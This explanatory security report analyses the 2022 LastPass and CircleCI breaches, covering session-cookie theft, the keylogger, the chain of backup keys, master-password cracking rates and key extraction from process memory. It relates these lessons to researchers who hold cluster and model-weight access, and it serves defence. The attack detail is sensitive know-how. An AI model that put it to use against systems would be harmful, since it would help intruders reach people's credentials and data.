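# Engineer workstation compromises at LastPass and CircleCI, and their lessons for researchers with cluster and storage access

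## How an engineer's computer can give access to production systems

In the second half of 2022, intruders broke into two software companies, LastPass and CircleCI, through computers that engineers used for work. In both cases, the intruder collected passwords, keys or logged-in sessions from an engineer's computer and used these credentials to reach data that the engineer had permission to reach. A credential is anything that proves identity or grants access. A production system is one that serves customers or holds live data, rather than one that programmers use for development.

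In August 2022 an intruder got into two computers used by staff at LastPass, which makes a password manager. One was a software developer's company laptop, and the other was the home desktop of a senior engineer who helped to run the company's infrastructure. The intruder used the laptop to reach source code and the home computer to get keys to the backups of the customer database, then copied those backups over the following weeks. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, later fined LastPass's UK company £1,228,283. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the intruder obtained the unencrypted email addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK and the encrypted passwords and notes of 1,216,107 people.

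CircleCI runs a service that builds and tests its customers' software. On 16 December 2022, malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop and stole the engineer's logged-in session. On 22 December, the intruder copied secrets that customers had stored with CircleCI. CircleCI (2023) disclosed a security incident on 4 January 2023 and advised all customers to replace their stored secrets. A later incident report described the infected laptop and the stolen session.

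### What the two companies hold

A LastPass customer keeps passwords, payment details and private notes in an encrypted account, called the vault, and unlocks it with one master password. The customer's device encrypts the vault. To make the key, it combines the master password with the username and runs the result through a one-way function, by default 100,100 times in 2022. One more round produces a second value, which the device sends to LastPass so that the company can check later logins. LastPass never receives the master password or the key, so it cannot decrypt the vaults it stores. It could read the website addresses saved in each vault, which were not encrypted this way, and its customer records, which included names, billing addresses, phone numbers and the network addresses from which people connected.

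LastPass routinely copied this whole database to S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), so that it could recover from a disaster. A backup that nobody can open is no use after a disaster, so some members of staff had to have the keys. One of the necessary keys lay in the employee vaults of four senior engineers. (An employee vault is the LastPass account in which a LastPass employee kept work passwords and keys.)

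Toubba (2023), LastPass's chief executive, wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the intruder had entered development and backup storage but never production systems. This is narrowly accurate, since the live service ran in LastPass's own data centres. But the backups contained a copy of the live customer database, so the distinction made little difference to customers.

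CircleCI has to handle its customers' secrets in usable form. When a customer's programmers change their code, CircleCI's machines fetch the new version, build it and run its tests. To do that they need credentials for systems that belong to other companies, such as a token for reading the code on GitHub or a key to the customer's AWS account. Customers store many of these credentials as environment variables, which are named values that CircleCI passes to a program when it starts. CircleCI can encrypt them in storage, but its machines have to decrypt them for every build that uses them. Engineers who maintain these machines need access to them, and the engineer whose laptop the malware infected could generate access tokens for production as part of the job.

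### Passwords, sessions and keys

A service usually checks a password against a scrambled copy that it stores. Scrambling helps protect the password if someone steals the service's records, but not if a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, is running on the computer where the person types it. A keylogger captured the LastPass engineer's master password.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof besides the password. LastPass protected its employees' accounts with one-time codes. An app and the service share a secret, called the seed, and each uses the seed and the current time to calculate a short code that soon expires. Someone who has only the password cannot log in. But the seed is stored and can be stolen. Toubba listed copies of customers' authenticator seeds among the things the intruder took.

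Single sign-on (SSO) gives each employee one login for many of an organisation's services, instead of a separate password for each. The company can then enforce MFA in one place and shut a departing employee out of all those services at once. But SSO also makes a single successful login much more valuable to a thief.

A website receives each click as a separate request, so without a session token it would have to ask for the password every time. A session token is data, stored after login, that lets a browser or program continue without logging in again. In a browser, it is called a session cookie. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for logging in to government systems, a session continues because the user's software has a secret issued at login. The software can present the secret itself or prove cryptographically that it holds it. If it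 presents the secret itself, a copy works as well as the original. NIST advises against keeping secrets used this way after the browser or computer restarts.

A trusted-device cookie does less than a session cookie, which lets a thief in without the password or the second-factor code. A trusted-device cookie is a stored marker that lets a user skip the second factor on a previously used device, but the service still requires the password. The LastPass intruder had both the engineer's master password and trusted-device cookie, which were enough to log in.

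Programs also need credentials, and usually no one is there to enter a code from a phone. An access key lets a program call a cloud provider's services, in this case those of AWS. Unless the owner has restricted its use, anyone who has the key can use it until the owner replaces it.

Encryption at rest keeps stored data unreadable until an authorised program requests it. It protects against someone who steals the disks, but not against someone who has the keys. LastPass encrypted its S3 backups with an SSE-C key, which Amazon's customer, here LastPass, supplies. The intruder obtained both that key and the access key, and so got the customer records in readable form. CircleCI had also encrypted its stored data, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running process (a program that was using them at the time) and so could potentially read the copied data.

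The contents of LastPass customers' vaults were better protected, because LastPass had no key to them for a thief to steal. The thief could still try to guess master passwords on the stolen copies, and LastPass could not slow the guessing down. Toubba (2022), in *Notice of Security Incident*, estimated that guessing a master password would take millions of years with generally available technology if the customer used the default settings. But according to *LastPass breach update* (2023), a blog post critical of LastPass, the company had not applied its newer settings to existing accounts, and some of them still ran the one-way function only once, so each guess took far less computation. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read vault contents in unencrypted form.

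### One login from start to finish

Take an engineer who manages production servers through an internal web page, at a company that uses both SSO and MFA.

1. In the morning she opens the page. Her browser has no session cookie for it, so the page redirects her to the company's SSO service.
2. She types her password, and the SSO service checks it.
3. The SSO service asks for a second proof, and she types the code from her phone. MFA has now done all of its work for the day.
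4. The SSO service generates a long random value, records it against her name and sends it to her browser as a cookie. It also confirms her identity to the server page, which issues a session cookie of its own.
5. For the rest of the day her browser attaches the page's cookie to every request. The server looks up the value, finds her name and carries out the command. It does not ask for the password or the code again.
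6. In the afternoon malware on her laptop copies the cookie and sends it to an intruder, who loads it into a browser on another continent. The server receives the same value, finds the same name and carries out the intruder's commands.
7. This goes on until the session expires or someone at the company cancels it.

A better second factor would not have changed the outcome. If she had used a hardware security key instead of a phone code at step 3, an intruder would have found that step harder to get through, but could have copied the cookie from step 4 just as easily. NIST's *Session Management* says that "the ability to hijack a session is as damaging as an authentication failure".

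The cookie is also not hard to find. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a catalogue of intruders' techniques, in which *Steal Web Session Cookie* lists the disk, the browser's memory and network traffic as places to look. Many cookies stay valid for a long time even if nobody is using the website. *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, also in the catalogue, describes how an intruder can import a stolen cookie into another browser and act as the user while it remains valid.

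The CircleCI intrusion followed this pattern closely. The intruder used a stolen session, which the company described as "2FA-backed" (2FA, two-factor authentication, is MFA with exactly two proofs), to impersonate the engineer from a remote location. LastPass's software developer had also passed MFA before the intruder began to act under the developer's name. The ICO calls this tailgating, like slipping through a door behind an employee with a badge. In the attack through the LastPass engineer's home computer, the intruder instead started a new login with the stolen password, and the trusted-device cookie let the intruder skip step 3.

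### Reading a secret, using it, and carrying it away

Malware on an engineer's computer can do three things with a credential, and a defence against one may not stop the others.

Malware on an engineer's computer can read the credentials that give access to production systems. If it runs with the engineer's permissions, it can generally open the files the engineer can open, and often read the browser's stored data and record keystrokes too. A stolen credential may not be usable on its own, however. The LastPass intruder obtained the SSE-C key through the compromise of a developer, but the key was encrypted, and the intruder couldn't use it until they got a second key from another engineer's vault.

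An intruder can also use a credential on the engineer's computer without copying it. Commands sent through the infected machine look like the engineer's own because they come from the usual device and network address. This works even when the key can't be extracted from a security chip, because malware can send the chip requests to use the key. However, the intruder loses this route when the machine is switched off.

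The intruder can also copy the credential and use it from another machine, as happened with the CircleCI session. Switching off or even wiping the laptop then doesn't end the access, which lasts until the credential expires or is rotated (replaced, with the old one made useless). Use from elsewhere does leave traces, and CircleCI published eight network addresses the intruder had used, along with the names of several data centres and a VPN provider. (A VPN routes traffic through another network and hides where it started.) The LastPass intruder also used VPN services to hide the origin of the activity in the developer's name. The published accounts do not make clear how much of that activity passed through the developer's laptop.

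Credential theft is worst when the credentials are for someone else's system. CircleCI could examine its own logs, but only its customers could check whether the intruder had used the stolen keys on their systems. By the time CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access.

A machine-learning researcher's laptop gives access to sensitive systems in much the same way as these engineers' machines. The researcher uses the same kinds of passwords, sessions and access keys to log in to the compute cluster, the group of machines on which models train, and to the storage that holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. MITRE's *Web Session Cookie* describes the theft of sessions for AI applications and their supporting services in nearly the same terms as for any other website. An intruder who steals a session with permission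 to download a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, gets that permission too.

### Where the evidence comes from

The main source for LastPass is the ICO's notice of November 2025, which is unusually detailed about individual keys and dates. It relies heavily on information from LastPass and is not an independent forensic investigation. Most of its technical footnotes refer to letters and submissions from LastPass's lawyers. LastPass argued that this reliance should count in its favour when the fine was set, and the ICO replied that it is inevitable in any notice of this kind. The notice covers only individual customers in the UK, a fraction of LastPass's millions of users and more than 100,000 business customers. Nobody established how the intruder got into the developer's laptop, partly because the intruder had covered the tracks and partly because a scheduled system upgrade happened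 at the same time. The ICO also had no evidence to confirm that one person or group carried out both halves of the attack, so this report uses "the intruder" only for convenience.

LastPass's later statements correct earlier ones, so their dates matter. In December 2022 Toubba told business customers who logged in through their employer's own identity service that they did not need to do anything, because the backups did not contain the fragments of their hidden master passwords. In March 2023 he acknowledged that the intruder had taken a database containing one of those fragments, along with the database's decryption key.

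The accounts of the engineer's MFA also differ slightly. TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer* quotes a company update saying the intruder captured the master password "after the employee authenticated with MFA". TechTarget asked how the MFA worked but had received no answer when it published. The ICO's version, which includes the stolen trusted-device cookie, comes from a letter of May 2023. Both could be true if the cookie dated from one of the engineer's own logins. The ICO's version is the better one to rely on because it is later and more specific, and it explains how the intruder got past the second factor.

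The main source on the CircleCI compromise is the company's own incident report, published within weeks, while the investigation was still going on. CircleCI based its findings on its authentication, network and monitoring tools, system logs, and log analyses from its partners, and hired outside specialists to check them. The report clearly explains what the stolen session made possible, but it does not explain how the malware got onto the laptop or give the number of customers whose secrets the intruder copied. CircleCI advised anyone who had stored secrets on the platform during the period to assume that the intruder had them.

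## How the LastPass intruder reached the customer backups

### The keys to the backups

To read a LastPass backup, the intruder needed both the AWS access key to fetch it from S3 and the SSE-C key to decrypt it. Amazon's servers encrypt and decrypt the files with the SSE-C key but do not store it, so the customer has to send it with every request.

An automatic backup system also needs the SSE-C key whenever it writes a file, so LastPass could not keep the key offline. The company managed its servers with an automation tool that takes its code, templates and settings from a source code repository, a central store for such files. According to the ICO, LastPass encrypted the keys it kept there, including the SSE-C key. Using the SSE-C key therefore required a third secret, the key to decrypt it. LastPass kept this decryption key outside the repositories, in the employee vaults of four senior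 engineers.

| Secret | Where LastPass kept it | How the intruder got it |
|---|---|---|
| SSE-C key, in encrypted form | A source code repository | Through a developer's company laptop |
| Decryption key for the SSE-C key | The employee vaults of four senior engineers | Through one engineer's home computer |
| AWS access key | Outside the repositories, in that engineer's vault among other possible places | Through the same home computer |

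The arrangement protected the backups against someone who stole only the code. But the targeted engineer's vault contained both the AWS access key and the decryption key, so by getting into two computers the intruder could collect all three secrets that LastPass had to protect.

Keeping both keys in one vault was convenient because an engineer restoring a database in an emergency needs both. Because four people held the decryption key, an intruder who already had the code could target whichever of them had the most vulnerable computer.

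### The developer's laptop

The intruder got the code through a MacBook Pro that LastPass had issued to a software developer. On 11 August 2022 the developer's account set off an alert by trying to run commands it had no permission to run, and LastPass traced the activity to the laptop. According to BetaNews' *LastPass reveals details of August hack that gave threat actor access* (2022), the intruder had access to the company's development environment for four days.

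How the intruder got into the laptop is still unknown. The intruder hid the attack partly by tampering with the endpoint detection agent, a program that reports suspicious activity to the company. Because of this and a system upgrade at the same time, LastPass also could not establish everything the intruder did, so the known list of stolen material may be incomplete.

The intruder got in with the developer's own login, including MFA, and copied 14 of about 200 repositories. These contained source code, internal scripts, company credentials (some of them unencrypted) and the encrypted SSE-C key. The intruder also accessed technical documentation, including internal online forums, that described how the development environment worked.

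LastPass kept no customer data in the development environment. In mid-September 2022 Toubba told customers that the company's design and controls had kept the intruder away from their data. This was true of the laptop intrusion, but by then, without LastPass's knowledge, the intruder had begun copying customer backups with keys from the engineer's home computer.

### The engineer's home computer

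Toubba later acknowledged that the intruder had used information from the laptop intrusion to choose the next target. According to *LastPass breach update*, the intruder learned from it that only four engineers had the keys. Paganini (2023) reported in *LastPass* that, according to the company, the intruder had also used information from a third party's data breach.

On 12 August, within hours of the activity on the developer's laptop, the intruder broke into the personal desktop computer of one of the four engineers, who was based in the US. The intruder got in through Plex Media Server, a program that people run at home to store films and music and stream them to other devices. The engineer used Plex privately, not for work.

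The engineer's copy of Plex had a known flaw from 2020 (CVE-2020-5741) that let an outsider run commands on the computer remotely. Updating Plex would have removed the flaw. LastPass told the journalist Dan Goodin that the engineer was running an earlier, unpatched version, and that this was not a zero-day attack, meaning one that uses a flaw for which no fix exists yet. *LastPass breach update* at first named a different flaw, from 2018, and corrected this after Plex identified the right one.

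The flaw alone does not explain the break-in, because it works only for someone who already has administrator access to the media server. How the intruder got that access is unknown. The ICO says the intruder came in through the engineer's Plex account. A password exposed in the third party's data breach would explain this, but no investigator has confirmed that the intruder used one.

Once inside, the intruder installed a keylogger and waited for the engineer to type a master password. LastPass gave its employees two accounts, one for work credentials and a free one for personal passwords, and let them link the two so that one master password opened both. Linking was common among the staff, and LastPass had promoted the feature to its business customers since May 2019. This engineer had linked the accounts and opened both on the home computer. So even when looking up the password for a personal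 website, the engineer could have typed the master password that protected the keys to the customer backups. The ICO points out that with separate passwords, the intruder would have had to stay undetected until the engineer opened the work account.

The intruder had also copied the engineer's trusted-device cookie and used it to get past MFA. From then on, the intruder could open the employee vault without going through the home computer. LastPass restricted its internal network to company laptops with its own VPN software, but the intruder did not need that network, because staff could reach their vaults over the internet and the backups were in Amazon's cloud.

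Alberta's privacy regulator, the OIPC, also looked into the breach. According to its *P2023-ND-014* (2023), LastPass said the intruder exported the vault's own entries and the contents of shared folders. These included notes with the keys to the S3 backups, other cloud storage and backups of some critical databases.

The ICO left open whether the same people attacked both computers. According to Packet Storm's *LastPass Says Employees Home Computer Was Hacked And Corporate Vault Stolen*, the methods differed so much that investigators did not see at first that the attacks were directly related. They were certainly related, since opening the backups required material from both computers. If one group passed the stolen code to another, it had to do so quickly, because the intruder had access to the development environment for only four days and the attack on the home computer followed within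 hours. One group, or two in close contact, therefore seems the more likely explanation.

### What happened on which day

The ICO's notice and the company's notice of March 2023, which the OIPC quotes, give different dates for the copying.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder breaks into the home computer and gets past MFA | ICO |
| 12 August to 26 October | The intruder explores LastPass's cloud storage and copies data from it | LastPass, in OIPC |
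| 16 to 18 August | LastPass replaces its AWS access keys | ICO |
| 19, 20 and 22 August | The intruder opens the engineer's employee vault, and exports its contents on 20 August | ICO |
| 19 August to 22 September | The intruder copies the backups | ICO |
| 8 to 22 September | The intruder copies five pieces of the customer database | LastPass, in OIPC |
| 15 and 22 October | The intruder attempts unusual actions, which set off alerts | ICO |

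The ICO's account implies that the intruder got into the vault on 12 August and found the AWS access key and the decryption key there. If the later key change covered that access key, it was useless after 18 August and the intruder had to go back for the new one. This would explain the next recorded visit, on 19 August, the day the copying began according to the ICO. The vault was exported a day later, but someone who has a vault open can read a single key without exporting everything. This order of events is inferred from the dates.

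The two dates for the start of the copying are harder to reconcile. LastPass stored its customer database in shards, or pieces of a split database, and listed the five shard backups that the intruder copied, dated 20, 30 and 31 August and 8 and 16 September. None of these existed on 19 August, so if the list is complete, the intruder copied something else that day. The backup storage also contained material such as configuration data and credentials for outside services, and the company's shorter period may cover only the customer database. But the ICO, citing Amazon's logs, applies the longer period to customers' vault data as well, so that part of the conflict remains. LastPass and the ICO agree that the copying stopped on 22 September.

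The period from 12 August to 26 October is the easiest to fit into the timeline, because it covers the intruder's exploring as well as the copying. It begins on the day of the attack on the home computer. It ends more than a month after the last known copying, so the intruder still had some access in October and was trying to do more with it.

For customers, the dates of the backups matter more than when the intruder copied them. According to *LastPass breach update*, the theft affected people with active accounts between 20 August and 16 September 2022. LastPass itself said the theft did not affect accounts created after that period.

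### What the intruder took

LastPass gave the ICO separate totals for each kind of data on its UK customers. Besides the email addresses of the 1,631,410 people affected, the intruder obtained the following in readable form:

- the network addresses of the devices that these people used to open their vaults
- the telephone numbers of 248,407 people
- the names of 159,809 people
- the physical addresses of 118,103 people.

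The encrypted vault contents came from 1,216,107 people and included usernames, passwords, secure notes and saved form entries. According to TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, the stolen backups covered roughly 30 million vaults worldwide.

The intruder could read the website addresses in the vaults because the customer's device encrypted the passwords but not the addresses. The addresses were protected only by the encryption of the whole stored database. LastPass held the key to that encryption, and it was among the keys the intruder had stolen. The intruder could also read the paths to LastPass software installed on customers' computers and, in some cases, email addresses.

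The ICO pointed out that a list of the websites where a customer has accounts could help a criminal with phishing, by posing as a company the customer really uses. The list could also help a thief decide which vaults to attack first. The web address of a cryptocurrency exchange, for example, suggests that a vault may contain something worth the effort.

When a business customer's employees logged in through their employer's own identity service, LastPass assembled their hidden master passwords from two parts: K1, which stayed with the customer, and K2, which the intruder stole. *LastPass breach update*, citing an analysis by Chaim Sanders, reports that K1 was the same for everyone at a company and that any employee could extract it. A thief who got into one employee's computer could therefore decrypt the whole company's stolen vaults without guessing any passwords. Companies could not easily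 fix this because LastPass had made K1 complicated to reset.

### How a thief can guess a master password

For individual customers, the thief had to guess the master password. LastPass cannot limit the number of attempts on a stolen copy, so the thief can guess as fast as their computers allow.

The thief combines a likely password with the customer's username, which is normally an email address and which the thief already has. The thief runs the result through the same one-way function that LastPass uses, for the same number of rounds, and tries to decrypt the vault with the resulting key. If the output makes sense, the guess was right; otherwise the thief tries another password. Because the username makes the key different for each customer, the thief cannot test one guess against all 30 million vaults at once. MFA does not help because the second factor is not used to make the key.

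Trying G passwords takes G × N / R seconds, where N is the number of rounds per guess and R is the number of rounds the thief's machine computes per second. The table assumes that R is ten billion and compares a list of a billion commonly used passwords with every possible random eight-character password made from the 94 letters, digits and symbols on a keyboard (about 6.1 million billion combinations).

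| Rounds per guess | One billion common passwords | All random eight-character passwords |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 7 days |
| 5,000 | 8 minutes | 97 years |
| 100,100 | 2.8 hours | 1,900 years |
| 600,000 | 17 hours | 11,600 years |

A thief with a hundred such machines would need a hundredth of the time. Adding characters slows the thief far more than adding rounds does. On the same machine, trying every possible password of twelve random characters at 100,100 rounds would take more than a hundred billion years. But few people memorise random characters, and a master password on a list of common passwords would be guessed in less than a day at any of these settings.

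LastPass accounts have used every setting in the table. The default was 100,100 rounds, some old accounts had a single round, and after the theft LastPass introduced a default of 600,000 for new accounts. *LastPass breach update* describes an old test account with 5,000 rounds and an eight-character master password, although LastPass had required longer passwords for new accounts since 2018.

Changing the master password after the theft did not protect the stolen copy of the vault, which still opens with the old password. Customers had to change the passwords stored inside the vault so that the old ones would be useless to anyone who opened the copy.

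### The cryptocurrency thefts

Cryptocurrency is particularly vulnerable to this kind of theft. Whoever has the private key to a wallet can transfer the money in it, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. An owner whose key is stolen can't change it like a password and has to move the money to a new wallet. Some LastPass customers kept private keys in their vaults, or seed phrases, which are lists of words that wallet software can use to recreate the keys.

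In March 2023 Toubba wrote that LastPass had found no credible sign that anyone was selling the stolen data, and that nobody had contacted the company with demands. By September, security researchers were telling Krebs on Security, a computer crime news site, that they were seeing six-figure thefts several times a month, apparently from people whose master passwords had been cracked.

US investigators later came to a similar view. In March 2025 federal prosecutors in California filed a *Complaint for Forfeiture* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), asking a court to award the government about $23.6 million in cryptocurrency that they linked to a theft. A Secret Service agent wrote the complaint. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the agent had learned from FBI agents that thieves got into several victims' accounts using data and passwords stored in the victims' online password manager.

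According to Protos' *Ripple’s Chris Larsen lost $150M in XRP after LastPass hack*, thieves took 283 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, worth around $150 million, in January 2024. That was much more than the sum recovered. ZachXBT, a cryptocurrency theft investigator, identified the victim as Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple. The complaint did not name LastPass, but Paganini (2025), in *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches*, noted that the dates it gave for the password manager's breaches matched LastPass's. Investigators had also found no evidence that anyone had hacked the victim's devices.

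The Larsen case fits the guessing explanation less well than its size might suggest. CryptoSlate's *Ripple co-founder's $150M hack tied to LastPass password vault breach* reports that he had protected the vault with a long, unique password. If the password was also random, the arithmetic above makes it very unlikely that anyone guessed it within about sixteen months. The password may have been long but predictable, or the account may have used an old setting with few rounds. The thieves may also have got the keys another way. CryptoSlate mentions that devices could stay logged in for up to 30 days, and press accounts of the complaint disagree about whether Larsen or an associate put the keys in the vault. The complaint contains the government's allegations, not a court's findings.

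TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, traced more than $35 million that it links to the stolen vaults. In late 2024 and early 2025, about $28 million of this passed through Wasabi Wallet, a program that combines many people's payments to hide who paid whom. TRM Labs found about another $7 million in a wave of thefts that it identified in September 2025.

TRM Labs noticed that the thieves loaded stolen keys into the same wallet software, which left the same technical features in their transactions. The thieves quickly exchanged other currencies for Bitcoin and moved it through addresses that they used only once. To follow the money through Wasabi, the analysts matched groups of deposits with groups of withdrawals that were similar in total value and timing. Much of the money ended up at two Russian exchanges. The company thinks Russian criminals were probably involved, though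 it does not claim to know who broke into LastPass.

This is fairly good evidence that the same people were behind many of the thefts, but weaker evidence that the keys came from LastPass vaults, because TRM Labs does not explain how it established that for each victim. According to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*, ZachXBT counted $12.38 million stolen from LastPass users on 16 and 17 December 2024. Those dates fall within the months covered by TRM Labs' $28 million figure, so the two sums may overlap and should not be added together.

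The ICO reached a different conclusion when it fined LastPass in November 2025, eight months after the US complaint. In the notice, the ICO said it had seen no evidence that anyone had accessed vault data in unencrypted form or that customers had suffered material harm. *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), the ICO's short public summary, went further, stating that the vault data "remained encrypted at all times, even after exfiltration". The notice does not mention the US case or the cryptocurrency thefts.

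The ICO's statement that it saw no evidence is plausible but carries limited weight, because neither LastPass nor the ICO could see what a thief did with a copy on the thief's own computers. The ICO also relied largely on what LastPass told it, and it considered individual customers in the UK, while Larsen is an American businessman. The ICO could not have checked the stronger claim that the data stayed encrypted after the theft. That claim is also in tension with the ICO's own warning in the notice that brute-force attacks might still harm customers.

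Thieves could have opened the vaults of customers with weak master passwords even if LastPass's encryption worked as designed, because a correctly guessed password decrypts a vault just as it does for the customer. Given the FBI's view and the thefts that continued for years, this likely happened to some customers. It is unknown how many vaults the thieves opened, or whether any belonged to the UK customers whom the ICO counted.

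## How the CircleCI intruder reached customer secrets

The CircleCI intruder needed to infect only one laptop, whereas the LastPass intruder had to collect keys from two computers. Within a week of infecting the laptop, the CircleCI intruder was copying customers' secrets.

### Six days in December

The malware got onto the engineer's laptop on Friday, 16 December 2022, and CircleCI's antivirus software did not detect it. CircleCI later published the names of the malicious files so that other companies could search for them. They were a disk image called PTX-Player.dmg, an application called PTX.app and two hidden log files. The .dmg and .app formats are used on Macs, so the laptop was evidently a Mac. The disk image's name suggests that the malware posed as a media player.

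The malware copied the engineer's SSO session cookie, and the intruder used it from another location to impersonate the engineer. An SSO cookie is more useful to a thief than a cookie for a single website, because the SSO service normally accepts it in place of a password and a code whenever the browser opens another of the organisation's services. An intruder with that cookie may be able to log in to services that the engineer has not opened for weeks.

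CircleCI did not say which day the malware stole the cookie. The intruder's first known activity in the company's systems was on Monday, 19 December, and CircleCI believes it was exploration. The three-day gap after the infection may be only because the malware had to wait over the weekend for the engineer to log in. On Thursday, 22 December, the intruder copied data from some of CircleCI's databases and other stores. CircleCI has no record of the intruder in its production systems after that day. It learned of the intrusion a week later, when a customer raised the alarm.

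### An engineer who could create new credentials

The engineer had permission to generate access tokens for production systems as part of the job. CircleCI gave this permission as the reason the intruder could reach the data. It did not say outright that the intruder had generated any tokens, but that seems the likely reason it mentioned the permission.

The security news site The Daily Swig wrote that the intruder had used "forged" tokens, a word CircleCI did not use. A forged token is one made without the system that normally issues tokens. Here the issuing system most likely produced genuine tokens when the engineer's account requested them. If so, checking each token against the list of issued ones would have found nothing wrong.

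Letting engineers generate tokens when they need them is often safer than giving them permanent keys, because a token can expire after a few hours. But an intruder who takes over an engineer's session can generate tokens too. The CircleCI intruder could therefore have got into production even if the engineer's laptop held no production keys.

New tokens also make it harder to remove an intruder. They were never on the infected laptop, so wiping it does not affect them. Logging the engineer out ends the stolen session, but on many systems the tokens the session created keep working until they expire or someone cancels them. Investigators therefore have to find everything the engineer's account created after the infection, as well as the credentials that were on the laptop.

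A researcher whose account can create access keys for the storage that holds model weights can likewise lose the weights through a stolen session, even if no storage key is on the laptop at the time.

According to The Daily Swig, some security specialists criticised CircleCI for weak access controls on its production systems, while others praised it for publishing so much detail. The criticism seems fair, because on 4 January 2023 CircleCI removed production access from nearly all its employees and could evidently keep the service running, at least for a while, with only a very small group holding that access. The company wrote that "a security incident is a systems failure" and did not blame the engineer.

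### Why encryption at rest did not help

All the data the intruder copied was encrypted in CircleCI's storage. The way a service of this kind handles a customer's AWS key explains why encryption didn't protect the data.

1. The customer saves the key as an environment variable. The service encrypts it and writes the encrypted version to a database.
2. A programmer at the customer changes some code, which starts a build.
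3. One of the service's programs reads the encrypted value from the database, decrypts it and passes the readable AWS key to the machine that runs the build.
4. The build uses the AWS key to log in to the customer's cloud account.

The program needs the encryption key for step 3. Because builds start at all hours, with nobody there to type a password, such a program typically keeps the key in its memory while it runs. Operating systems let an administrator read a running program's memory so that engineers can find faults, and an intruder with the same rights can search that memory for the key.

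The CircleCI intruder took encryption keys from a running process and the encrypted data from the databases. With both, the intruder could decrypt the data later, on any computer, without CircleCI noticing.

CircleCI wrote that the keys let the intruder "potentially access the encrypted data". By 30 December it had confirmed that the intruder held the GitHub token of the customer who had raised the alarm. The simplest explanation is that the token was among the copied data and the intruder had decrypted it.

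CircleCI did not describe how it had arranged its keys, and that arrangement determines how much more the intruder could read. If one key protected many customers' secrets, stealing it from memory would have let the intruder read them all. If each customer had a separate key, the intruder could have read only the secrets whose keys were in memory at the time.

A company can make this kind of theft harder by keeping the encryption key in a separate device that decrypts data on request and never gives out the key. An intruder could still send requests to the device, as with a laptop's security chip, but the company could count them and notice an unusual number.

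LastPass could avoid the problem for passwords in its customers' vaults because the customer is present to type the master password, whereas CircleCI's customers are usually absent when their secrets are needed. Encrypted model weights are more like CircleCI's secrets, because a training job has to be able to decrypt a checkpoint when no one is present, and anyone who takes over the job can decrypt it too.

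### What the stolen secrets opened

The intruder copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys, many of which gave access to systems outside CircleCI. Karmi, Czudnowski and colleagues (2023) at Mitiga, a company that investigates cloud break-ins, explained in *CircleCI Cybersecurity Incident Hunting Guide* where customers could look for signs that someone had used these secrets. They warned that replacing the secrets was not enough, because an intruder might already have used them to get into the customer's other services.

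Their guide covers four services that CircleCI's customers commonly connected and lists the records each service kept by default.

| Service | Credential stored in CircleCI | Activity recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Personal access token or SSH key (a key for logging in to another computer) | Copying of code with the usual Git commands, for 7 days; other events, for about six months |
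| AWS | Access key | Management actions, for 90 days; no record of who read or wrote files in S3 |
| Google Cloud | Key for a service account, which is an account for programs | Administrative changes, for 400 days; almost no record of who read data |
| Microsoft Azure | Login for a program | Logins, for 7 days on the free licence and 30 on the paid ones; changes to resources, for 90 days, but not reading |

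CircleCI did not warn the public until 4 January, 13 days after the theft. By then, GitHub's default record of copied code went back only to 28 December. If the intruder had copied a customer's code with an ordinary Git command on 23 December, the customer would have found no trace of it. Reading files from S3 left no trace unless the customer had already turned on extra logging. Karmi and colleagues pointed out that some companies connected CircleCI to GitHub with an employee's personal key, so the intruder's actions would have been mixed with that employee's own in the logs.

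CircleCI advised customers to search GitHub's records for downloads of whole repositories as compressed files, presumably because the intruder had used a stolen token to take someone's code that way.

When CircleCI published its incident report on 13 January, nine days after its warning, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to their other systems. Many customers could not have known whether the intruder had used their secrets, for the reasons in the table, so the actual number may have been higher. Customers also told the technology news site The Stack or said publicly that they had seen attempts to abuse cloud credentials they had stored in CircleCI, but it is unclear how many did.

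The count may still be roughly right, because an intruder with secrets from very many companies couldn't exploit them all in two weeks and may have wanted only a few.

### Software companies and their signing keys

Several of CircleCI's customers were software companies that had stored signing keys there. Such a company signs its packages with a private key, and the user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key before installing them. Someone who steals the private key can sign a malicious package that passes this check, though the thief still has to get people to download it, for example by breaking into the company's download site.

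Grafana Labs (2023), which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had stopped using CircleCI before the breach but still found two signing keys in its old account. It replaced the key for its Linux packages. The other key signed Helm charts, which are packages for installing software on a cluster. Grafana Labs decided to stop signing them because few users checked the signatures and keeping the key was not worth the risk. It found no suspicious activity and said with "a high level of confidence" that nothing of its own had been at risk.

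Grafana Labs could replace its own key in one place, but the old public key was also on the computers of users who had installed the software from the company's package repositories. They had to remove the old key and install the new one, and the instructions for doing this did not work on every system at first. People who used Grafana Labs' hosted service were not affected.

Datadog (2023), another monitoring company, found that it had stored an old signing key and its passphrase together in CircleCI. A passphrase protects a signing key from a thief who has only the key, but an automated build needs both to sign packages. Datadog asked customers to check whether any of their Linux machines still trusted the old key.

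HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing servers, replaced every secret it had stored in CircleCI or connected to it (*HCSEC-2023-01*, 2023). It planned to introduce a new Linux signing key on 23 January and revoke the old one on 24 April. This would give users three months to switch, but the old key would stay valid until then. HashiCorp reported that it had found no unauthorised access to its systems. InfluxData (2023), which makes a database, had its own Linux signing key in CircleCI and finished replacing it on 26 January, 22 days after CircleCI's warning.

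None of these companies could tell whether the intruder had copied its keys, so they replaced them on the assumption that any key in CircleCI at the time had been taken. Most of the known harm to customers came from replacing keys, and it affected companies that may never have had an intruder, as well as their users.

### What CircleCI did not explain

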